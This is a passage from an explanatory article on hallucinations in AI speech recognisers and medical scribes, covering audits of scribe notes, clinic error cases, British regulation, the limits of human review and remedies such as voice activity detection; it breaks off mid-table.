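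Vision models show the same behaviour when there is no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models about images that they never supplied. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often overall than normal findings.

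Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks without the images, though these figures again include lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Testing a model by asking it to guess may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer from text.

Whether a model invents things also depends on the form of the question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models given no image answered "no" every time they were asked whether an object was present. They scored about 50% but invented no objects. An open request for a description gives a model much more opportunity to invent them.

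Newer vision models still report seeing things that are not in the image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object. In 40% to 70% of cases, the models correctly said that the part was not visible, compared with 98% for people. It does not show whether newer models have improved on tests that leave out the whole image.

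Asadi and colleagues judged confidence by whether the model expressed doubt. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) measured numerical confidence scores in a milder test that replaced each image with a detailed written description. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and some of that drop must come from details the descriptions left out. But the models' confidence stayed high, so the expected calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254.

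## What has this meant for medical records?

AI scribes have put false diagnoses, drugs that nobody discussed and drug use that never happened into patients' notes and letters. It is much less clear how often speech recognition causes these errors, because most studies examine only the finished note, and either of a scribe's two stages can add something that nobody said. First, a recogniser transcribes the consultation. Then a language model turns the transcript into a note or letter, leaving out the small talk and arranging the rest under headings.

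Suppose again that a doctor coughs over a dose. If the recogniser writes "75", the language model will probably copy the number, and the note will match the transcript. If the recogniser leaves a gap, the language model may fill in the usual dose. The two notes would be identical, and only the transcript would show whether the recogniser or the language model had supplied the number.

### Whisper in the consulting room

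In October 2024, the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* drew attention to the transcription stage. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe built on Whisper by the company Nabla. Nabla had adapted the tool to medical language and estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

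Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. One had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he checked, and another had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These shares are far higher than the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found, but they are shares of whole recordings with any invented text, while the 1.4% is a share of segments about a sentence long.

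None of these figures comes from Nabla's scribe. The article's example of an invented treatment, "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from a Whisper transcription, not a Nabla patient's record. The investigation is good evidence that hospitals were relying on a recogniser known to invent text, but it does not document a false entry in anyone's notes. Burke and Schellmann point out that the effect on patients is hard to establish because consultations are confidential.

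Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It also said clinicians had to edit and approve each note, though this requirement might change. OpenAI said it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used researchers' findings in its updates. In a longer statement, published in PBS's *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*, it added that its usage policies prohibit using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions.

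Nabla's software erased the recordings of consultations, so nobody could check the transcripts against them. The company's chief technology officer said it did this for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Scribes have since become much more common. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of Australian GPs who regularly used one rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. England's health service now uses 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers have also begun to audit the notes in detail, but the products in the main audits are anonymous, so the results cannot show whether Nabla's scribe has improved.

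### An audit of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two scribes worked from audio, but Scribe A received a written transcript, so all its errors arose when it wrote the note.

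| Scribe | Input | Stages tested | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | transcript | note-writing | 21.3% |
| B | audio | transcription and note-writing | 40.4% |
| C | audio | transcription and note-writing | 42.3% |

The difference of about 20 percentage points between the rates doesn't measure the effect of transcription alone, because the three products also write notes differently. Some of the most common errors in B's and C's notes were unrelated to speech recognition. Both products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally do an examination at this point but couldn't, and C's note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". Scribe A's typical error was leaving out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. To isolate the effect of transcription,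 researchers would have to test the same product on the audio and then on a correct transcript.

The overall rate of 31.3% also depends on what counts as an error. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched every note and flagged 5,898 possible errors that it rated important enough to review. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each one against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify rejecting it. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one.

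Fox and colleagues repeated the review on 115 of the notes with a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two doctors checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 out of 33, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict count is too low or doctors tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

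The scribes had no access to patient records, which made some errors more likely. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%. The audit did not compare the scribes' notes with notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether scribes make records worse. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, but they did not use its products in the audit.

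In two consultations, scribes filled in inaudible speech, as with the dose hidden by a cough. In one, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. With a real patient, that could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In the other, the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

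The audit compared the notes with reference transcripts rather than the scribes' own transcripts, so it does not show which stage filled these gaps. "Inaudible" also means only that the transcriber could not make out the words. Scribe B may have picked up a faint "aspirin" that the transcriber missed, and a recogniser biased towards medical words may have turned a name that was actually spoken into "Gemzar". Someone would have to listen to the recordings again to find out.

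### Errors per sentence and per clinician

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by a language model and found hallucinations in about 191 of them (1.47%). The model had also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The study measured only note-writing, so "hallucination" here means a statement that the transcript does not support. The researchers are affiliated with Tortus AI, which has a commercial interest in the results.

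A rate per sentence always looks smaller than a rate per note. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, the chance of at least one in a 30-sentence note would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

With hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, more than a third of notes could contain at least one. The true share would be lower if hallucinations tended to cluster in the same notes.

Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluated a 16-week trial in hospital outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. Of the 43 staff who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including false drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits. This is a share of staff rather than of notes. The 100 clinicians in the trial averaged 75 consultations each, so the 47% could include people who noticed only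 one hallucination in all that time. Only a fifth of those who reported hallucinations said that they were frequent. The survey does not separate errors from the two stages, because a clinician who finds a false allergy in a note usually cannot tell which stage produced it.

Clinicians can report frequent errors in AI scribes' notes and still prefer them to their own. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK GPs, 32% of the 141 who used scribes reported errors often or always, while 55% rated the output as better than their standard notes. On the Gold Coast, a senior doctor rated 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and gave the scribe's notes an average of 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes about 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate.

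### Transcripts tested separately

Atwany and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 4.5% of clips from Primock57, the collection of mock consultations that also supplied the 57 British recordings in the audit by Fox and colleagues. This is among the few results on clinical speech that measure transcription alone. No language model rewrote the transcripts, so the errors all came from the recogniser. But GPT-4o mini judged which clips contained hallucinations, so the true rate may be lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many hallucinations would reach a finished note, because a note leaves out much of the transcript.

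Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, assessed the transcripts and notes produced by six commercial scribes. They played four recorded consultations to each scribe and compared the results with a verbatim transcript and notes written by doctors. They also added typing, nearby voices and interruptions. Irrelevant conversation and extra speakers made both the transcripts and the notes less accurate.

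Some scribes wrote excellent notes from slightly flawed transcripts, while others wrote weaker notes from better transcripts. The language model can apparently correct some of the recogniser's mistakes or leave them out. But its corrections also depend on what it expects, so they can go wrong for patients who take an unusual drug. The ratings used a three-point scale, so they don't show how many words the recognisers invented.

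Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which AI scribes recommended by the province took notes on two simulated consultations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information. These findings concern the finished notes, so they don't show how many of the errors came from the speech recogniser.

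### Cases from clinics

Sometimes the wording of an error is enough to trace it to one stage. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe errors at an Amsterdam cardiology clinic that uses a scribe built into Epic, its electronic record system. The table lists these with cases from patients in England and Australia and one from the audit of three scribes.

| What happened | What the scribe wrote | Probable error | Source |
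|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid | "plantenzorg" (plant care) | misrecognition | Meijer and de Jong |
| Mention of nebivolol, a heart drug | "patient reports no fun", in Dutch | misrecognition, then a summary error | Meijer and de Jong |
| The patient described their history of cancer | advice to continue chemotherapy | summary error | Meijer and de Jong |
| A doctor prescribed a drug | a different drug with a similar name | probably misrecognition | Stanciuc |
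| A test result read "null demyelination" | demyelination, a form of nerve damage | missing word, stage unknown | Stanciuc |
| Nobody discussed Prozac | an instruction to continue Prozac | invention, stage unknown | Stanciuc |
| The patient had never used psychedelic mushrooms | the patient was taking small doses of them | unknown | Gefen |
| A doctor suggested a thumb splint, then at once chose a wrist brace instead | the thumb splint as already applied | summary error | Fox and colleagues |

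The nebivolol case probably involved both stages. The Dutch for "no fun" is "geen lol", which sounds like the end of the drug's name. The recogniser seems to have replaced a rare word with two common ones, and the language model then turned them into a complaint from the patient. The splint mistake is the clearest summary error, because Scribe A was working from a written transcript that included the doctor's correction.

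The cause of the missing "null" is harder to identify. The recogniser may have missed the word, the language model may have dropped an unfamiliar phrase, or the scribe may have taken the result from the patient's record instead of from speech.

The mushroom case shows how an error can affect a patient outside the clinic. After surgery for kidney stones, Rebecca Green, an Australian, read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor suggesting that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs would harm her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription but could not determine how it had happened.

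The English cases came from Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, and appeared in the press in August 2026. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July, combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. One of these people, a healthcare professional, found a misdiagnosis in a summary of their own appointment. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Another said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

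These accounts show that false entries reach patients, but not how often, because people with a complaint are more likely to respond. The poll measured opinion and awareness, not errors. Nearly 90% of those who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

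### Regulation in Britain and elsewhere

In Great Britain, most scribes now fall outside the rules for medical devices. Earlier NHS guidance had indicated that many might be covered, according to *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) settled the question on 29 July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classes a scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests on its own, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review.

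Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its manufacturer's intended purpose. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes do the same thing, but only one is a medical device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Unintended output does not in itself change a product's purpose, so a scribe that sometimes invents a diagnosis can remain outside the medical device rules. A scribe designed to suggest diagnoses falls under them, even if its suggestions are usually right. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them.

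The ruling leaves much of the responsibility with clinicians and their employers. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to NHS organisations the same day, states that users must review and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates are dismayed, arguing that doctors are not trained to judge how accurate these products are.

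NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that suppliers must still meet a clinical safety standard, whether or not their product is a medical device. It also tells buyers to ask for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions, and warns that NHS organisations may be liable for claims. But it doesn't define how to count errors. The audit of three scribes shows that a supplier could report 28% or 97% for the same notes, depending on the method. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, so the rules may change again.

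Australia's regulator similarly treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes, according to Fox and colleagues. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration was still consulting on its approach to generative AI in medical devices.

### Why the recording matters

The transcript alone is not enough to prove that a recogniser inserted a sentence nobody said. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the transcript may even appear to confirm the false entry.

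The Gold Coast trial shows how this can distort an evaluation. The scribe scored 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, which Memon and colleagues defined as containing only information verifiable from the transcript. But the scribe had also written the transcript. If its recogniser had invented an allergy and the note had repeated it, the note could still have received full marks.

With the note, the transcript and the recording, an investigator can work out at which stage an error arose. If an allergy is in the note but not the transcript, the language model added it when writing the note. If it is also in the transcript, the investigator can check the recording to find out whether somebody mentioned it, said something that sounds like it, or did neither. If a cough drowned out a dose, the recording can at least show that the number in the note was a guess.

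The recording must be complete, because a drug that seems invented may have been mentioned ten minutes earlier. It should also include the audio as the recogniser received it, since some products filter out noise or remove long silences before transcribing. Reproducing the error is harder, because suppliers update their software, and Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three scribes. But the recording alone is enough to prove that nobody said a sentence.

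Time limits on keeping recordings can make this check impossible. The Amsterdam clinic's system deletes recordings one week after producing the note, but patients may not see a letter until much later. Healthwatch warns that errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice them. The patient is therefore the person most likely to dispute an entry, but may do so after the recording has been deleted.

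Keeping recordings for longer reduces patients' privacy, because a recording contains far more than the note, including things the patient never wanted on file. Burke and Schellmann describe a California lawmaker who refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long a product keeps the audio, the transcript and the note. How long it keeps the audio matters most when an entry is disputed.

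## Can a person checking the transcript catch inserted words?

A person who plays the recording should catch most words that a recogniser has inserted during silence. Insertions in unclear speech are harder to catch, because reading the transcript first can make people hear words they would not otherwise have heard. No one has reliably measured how often clinicians catch the words that today's AI scribes insert.

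Human review is still the main safeguard. Fox and colleagues note that the usual reassurance about scribes is that a clinician signs every note. NHS England requires users to approve the output. According to Respiratory Therapy, researchers who compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians for the US Veterans Health Administration recommend using scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits.

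### The missing "s"

People also fill in missing speech, often without noticing. Warren's 1970 paper *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* reports an experiment in which 20 students heard a recorded sentence about state governors meeting "their respective legislatures". Warren had replaced the first "s" in "legislatures", along with parts of the neighbouring sounds, with a cough of the same length (120 milliseconds).

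Nineteen of the twenty students said that no speech sound was missing, and the other picked the wrong sound. None could say exactly where the cough had occurred, and half placed it outside the word. Colleagues who knew about the edit still heard the "s" as clearly as the sounds that were really there. Warren called this effect phonemic restoration.

Only an "s" could have completed an English word there. Warren also describes an unpublished experiment by Sherman in which a cough came just before "ite", which ends several English words. When the rest of the sentence was about snarling dogs, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight". Context determined which word they heard, as the prior does in a recogniser.

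When Warren left a silent gap instead of a cough, listeners noticed the gap and knew where it was. Warren and Obusek also found, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, that listeners restored missing sounds less often when the gap was silent. So a checker who plays a silent pause should have little trouble rejecting an inserted "thank you for watching". Noise and mumbling are more likely to mislead them.

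Warren's restorations covered at most two or three neighbouring sounds, so they don't show that a listener would hear a whole dose under a cough. But people do hear whole phrases in very little sound. Moore and Skidmore (2019), in *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'*, give the example of a family member who answers a question with little more than a few nasal grunts. The listener correctly hears "I don't know", but might hear different words from the same grunts in another situation.

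### Sensitivity and bias

Warren's students may have really heard the "s", or they may have assumed it was there and reported the word as whole. Samuel (1981) found a way to separate these explanations. Samuel replaced a phoneme with noise in some recordings and added noise over the intact phoneme in others. Listeners had to say which version they were hearing. DePaul University's *Phonemic Restoration* demonstrates the two versions with the "l" in "battle".

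Signal detection theory turns their answers into two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a listener can tell the two versions apart, and bias (c) measures how far the listener leans towards one answer whichever version is playing:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of replaced sounds that the listener reports as replaced, and F is the share of intact sounds that the listener wrongly reports as replaced. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes −2.05. A positive c means the listener leans towards calling words intact.

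Here are two imaginary listeners:

| Listener | Calls the word whole when the sound is missing | Calls the word whole when the sound is there | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 98% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Anna can hear the difference but is reluctant to call a word damaged, while Ben cannot hear it. Warren's method would not distinguish the two, because every recording he used had a sound missing.

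Samuel found that expectation can affect both how well listeners detect that a sound is missing and how biased they are towards calling the word whole. They were worse at telling the two versions apart in real words than in made-up ones, and worse still if they were given the word in advance. A sentence that made the word likely mainly increased their bias. The method resembles recogniser tests that silence single words, since both compare responses with and without the sound.

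### Suggested words in a murder recording

Forensic researchers have tested what happens when people see a transcript of an unclear recording. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, used one minute of a very poor covert recording from an Australian murder trial. Seventy-six native English speakers first transcribed it without knowing what it was about. Fraser then divided them randomly into two groups, asked each group to find a different phrase in the recording, and invited them to transcribe it again.

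Fraser made up one phrase, "Adelaide bank account", because it vaguely fitted some of the syllables. The other, "at the start we made a pact", came from a detective's transcript. It had helped to convict the defendant, although later research found it inaccurate.

| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before seeing it | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
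| Heard it, or thought they did, in the expected place | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it there in the second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Listening again accounts for a little of the increase, since 4 of the 31 people (13%) who never saw "Adelaide bank account" also wrote it the second time. The fairest estimate of the effect of suggestion is therefore the difference between that 13% and the 80% among people who saw the phrase.

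The suggestion also changed what people wrote for other parts of the recording. Before seeing the made-up phrase, 3% of people wrote "bank" for the opening 15 seconds, where the phrase was not supposed to be, and afterwards 37% did.

Nobody knows what the speaker said. But 23 of the 24 people who wrote "Adelaide bank account" wrote nothing before or after it, though there were syllables on either side. Fraser takes this as a sign that they had fitted the phrase to part of the sound and ignored the rest.

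Most speech in a consultation is far clearer than this recording, so these percentages don't apply to a whole transcript. People also don't accept every suggestion, since most of the second group could not find the detective's phrase. The experiment is most relevant to mumbled and noisy passages where a recogniser has to rely on expectation and its guess will usually fit the sound at least vaguely.

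Cleaning up the audio may not help. The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* describes another of Fraser's experiments, on a recording that a documentary had "enhanced" to reveal four incriminating phrases. Without prompting, nobody heard anything like those phrases in either the original or the enhanced version, but some people heard them once Fraser suggested them.

Courts also rely on human review. According to Fraser and Loakes, judges tell jurors not to simply accept a transcript, and normally leave them to decide between competing versions. But telling jurors to listen carefully does not remove the effect that reading the transcript has on what they hear.

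### How much a checker's agreement is worth

Suppose a recogniser transcribes unclear speech as a phrase that has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. A checker listens and agrees with it. How much this agreement raises the odds depends on how often the checker would also have agreed with a wrong phrase. For wrong phrases, the table uses Fraser's results for "Adelaide bank account" before and after the suggestion. The rates for correct phrases are invented.

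| Checker | Hears the phrase if somebody said it | Hears the phrase if nobody said it | Chance that it is right after the checker agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript first | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| Listens first | 50% | 1% | 99.5% |

If a checker who reads the transcript first confirms a phrase, the odds that it is correct rise only from 4:1 to 4.75:1 (4 × 0.95 / 0.80), because this checker's judgement is not independent of the transcript. If a checker who listens first hears the phrase, the odds rise to 200:1 (4 × 0.50 / 0.01). The checker who listens first also misses half of the correct phrases, but failing to hear a phrase is weak evidence against it, lowering its chance of being correct only from 80% to 67%.

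Even a checker who hasn't read the recogniser's text can expect the same words. Someone who knows that most patients take 75 milligrams may hear "seventy-five" in a mumble for the same reason that the recogniser writes it.

Unlike a juror or a typist, the doctor who held the consultation was there. A doctor who remembers prescribing 40 milligrams can correct a "75" in the transcript without audio. Memory helps less with a patient's passing remark about an allergy, especially at the end of a long clinic.

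### How many errors reviewers miss

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that relying on review assumes clinicians do the review and are good at finding errors. They write that published evidence on AI scribes tests neither assumption. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, the survey of UK GPs, 57% of scribe users said they corrected errors often or almost always, but they could not report errors they had failed to notice.

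The closest measurement comes from older dictation software. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. A recogniser transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with the recording.

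| Version | All errors | Inserted words or phrases | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 8,161 | 2,200 | 468 | 63.6% |
| Edited by a transcriptionist | 461 | 99 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 81 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of insertions by more than 95%, but the doctors' review reduced it by only 18%. Doctors did better on clinically significant errors, roughly halving their number. Comparing the two groups is unfair to the doctors, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. Doctors also typically signed about a day after the edited note came back. With an AI scribe there is usually no transcriptionist, so the doctor has to find all the errors.

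These insertions include any added word, such as a "no" that turned an observed bile duct obstruction into an absent one, so not all of them are hallucinations in the strict sense. The 2016 software's errors may also have been easier to spot than a fluent sentence inserted by a newer recogniser.

The study probably missed some errors too. Students made the reference transcripts by listening to the recordings with the transcriptionists' versions in front of them. If a transcriptionist had left in a plausible false word, a student could have read it, thought they heard it, and put it in the reference. Errors were also hard to find. Two annotators found 329 errors between them in a sample of 33 notes, but only 171 were on both lists. Most of the others were minor changes to ordinary words.

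Experiments with other kinds of AI drafts suggest that doctors miss many errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the doctors missed each error. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

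*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a smaller test with a better result. An AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed them, and the one who did not was the least experienced. This is only one fabrication, and it concerned a physical procedure, which is easier to rule out than a word in a conversation.

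Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Checking a transcript is a different task, but these radiologists had the full evidence in front of them, while a doctor reviewing a note without its recording does not.

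### Marking speech as inaudible

Professional transcriptionists are allowed to mark a word they can't make out. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, transcriptionists left a blank between question marks for the doctor to fill in. In one note, the transcriptionist wrote that no foreign "??__??" was identified, where the doctor had said "material".

Whisper has a special token for a window without speech, but none for an unintelligible word. It can write a guess or leave the word out, and the sentence may look complete either way. If a cough hid a dose, a careful typist would leave a blank, but Whisper might write "75".

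Doctors don't always fill in the blanks. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 signed notes (7.4%), and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Later readers can still see that something is missing from these notes. But in another signed note, the recogniser had written "grown mass" instead of "groin mass" with no mark to warn readers, and two human reviewers had missed the error.

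A gap is also better for the checker, because it contains no suggested word. The doctor has to remember the dose or look it up, instead of deciding whether "75" looks right.

### Listening before reading

The research on priming suggests that a checker should listen to an unclear passage and write down what they hear before seeing the recogniser's version. Doing this for every passage would use up much of the time that scribes save. The dictations that Zhou and colleagues studied lasted almost six minutes on average, and transcribing takes longer than listening.

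Software could instead select the doubtful passages. On the earnings calls in HALAS, the detector that reads Whisper's internal values would flag roughly 940 of every 10,000 clips. Clips in the full collection average 7.5 seconds, so a checker could play the flagged ones in about two hours, compared with 21 hours for all 10,000. But the detector would miss about 50 clips with hallucinations, and a checker who finds nothing wrong in eight of every nine flagged clips may stop listening carefully.

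Checkers may mishear a passage if they read the recogniser's words first, as they would if the software highlighted a doubtful word and put a play button next to it. That design should still work for text written over silence, where there is no speech to misinterpret. For mumbled or noisy speech, the software could hide the words, play the passage with a few seconds on either side, and show the recogniser's version only after the checker has typed an answer or chosen "inaudible". Numbers, drug names, allergies and words such as "not" could go through this check even when no detector flags them.

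Raka and colleagues suggest training doctors on notes with planted errors and recording how many the doctors find. Hospitals could test review procedures in the same way, by adding false phrases to transcripts of simulated consultations. They would also need to count how often checkers reject words that somebody said, because a checker who rejected everything would find every planted phrase.

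## What reduces the insertions, and at what cost?

The best-supported way to stop a recogniser writing words over silence or noise is to remove those stretches before it transcribes the recording. In one comparison using Whisper large-v3, this reduced the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 47% to 5% and discarded no real speech, though the speech came from clearly read audiobooks. Methods that change the model or how it chooses words can prevent invented text just as well, but most lose some real speech or cause more errors in other languages. None of these methods could recover words hidden by noise, such as a dose spoken during a cough.

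A remedy should reduce invented words while keeping the words that people said. A program that always returned an empty transcript would get a perfect score on silence, so Zolkepli tested models on both non-speech audio and 6,267 text-to-speech clips of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 83 languages. Large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the phrases in these clips.

### Cutting out non-speech audio

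WhisperX, a program built around Whisper, runs a voice activity detector first and transcribes only the parts with speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* compared it with several other remedies for large-v3. The table's second column counts any text that remains after Whisper's own no-speech check, averaged over three collections of everyday sounds. The other columns show results on audiobooks.

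| Remedy | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, difficult | Clean speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.06% | 5.87% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold (0.5) | 46.0% | 4.15% | 5.87% | 0.08% |
| List of known phrases | 44.1% | not given | not given | not given |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 4.74% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 6.57% | 2.86% |
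| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 12.95% | 13.13% | 10.50% |

The researchers favour gated projection, their own method, which edits values inside the decoder. It left text on slightly fewer clips than the detector did, but it discarded about one in 35 clean speech clips, and its word error rate on clean speech was more than twice the detector's. The detector looks like the better choice on these figures. However, it may not be the only reason for the lower word error rate, because WhisperX also divides recordings into segments differently.

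Audiobooks are an easy test for a detector because the readers speak clearly and close to the microphone. A patient who mumbles from across the room is harder to detect. If the detector misses the patient's answer, the recogniser never receives it, and the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing. A more sensitive setting would keep more quiet speech but also let through more noise.

Detectors don't help with unclear words in the middle of a sentence. If a doctor coughs while saying a dose, there is speech on both sides of the cough, so the detector will probably keep the whole passage. It would also keep the sound of someone talking on a television in the waiting room, because that is real speech.

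Zolkepli argues that remedies outside the model stop working when a company runs Whisper on software that doesn't support them. This is a good objection to relying on Whisper's built-in thresholds, but a speech detector runs before the recogniser and can be combined with any software. A detector selected Zolkepli's 4,421 real recordings without speech, so it would have prevented all the invented text on them, and they can't be used to judge detectors. For the same reason, retraining the model has to improve results on the audio that a detector lets through.

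### Deleting known phrases

Whisper often invents the same phrases, so Barański and colleagues proposed keeping a list of common ones and deleting them from finished transcripts. In the comparison above, a list like this reduced the share of clips with text from 44.3% to 38.8% in one collection, but only from 76.1% to 75.4% in another.

The researchers built their own list from one collection of sounds because, they said, no public implementation was available. A longer list would probably have worked better. Zolkepli used a published list of 294 phrases from Barański and colleagues and another with more than 30,000 entries. But no list can catch an invented sentence that isn't already on it.

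Deleting every phrase on a list can also remove real speech, because the filter checks only the transcript, not the recording. Suppose patients say "thank you" in 90 of 100 consultations and the recogniser invents it in five. Deleting the phrase everywhere removes five false entries and 90 true ones. Deleting "subtitles by the amara org community" is much safer, since hardly anyone says it aloud, but it removes fewer false entries because Whisper invents that credit far less often than "thank you".

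Zolkepli's combined list of 40,891 phrases matched more than half of large-v3's outputs on recordings without speech, but it also matched roughly 18% to 22% of the model's outputs on clips from the same source that did contain speech. Some of those outputs may be inventions too, but many are probably things that people said. Zolkepli concludes that a list works only when the audio is already known to be blank. In that case, a detector could have removed the audio anyway.

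### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken the influence of expectation while the model is choosing words. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real audio and once with a silent recording of the same length. Chang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TAD*, give the usual way to combine them:

combined score = (1 + a) × score with audio − a × score with silence

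The scores are logits, and a, usually 0.5 or 1, sets the strength of the contrast. The contrast lowers the score of a token that scores highly even in silence, relative to one that scores highly only with the audio. The idea resembles subtracting the internal language model.

Suppose a doctor says "40" indistinctly, and only two doses are possible. The table uses invented scores and sets a to 1. It also shows what happens if a cough hides the dose.

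| Recording | Word | Score with audio | Score with silence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
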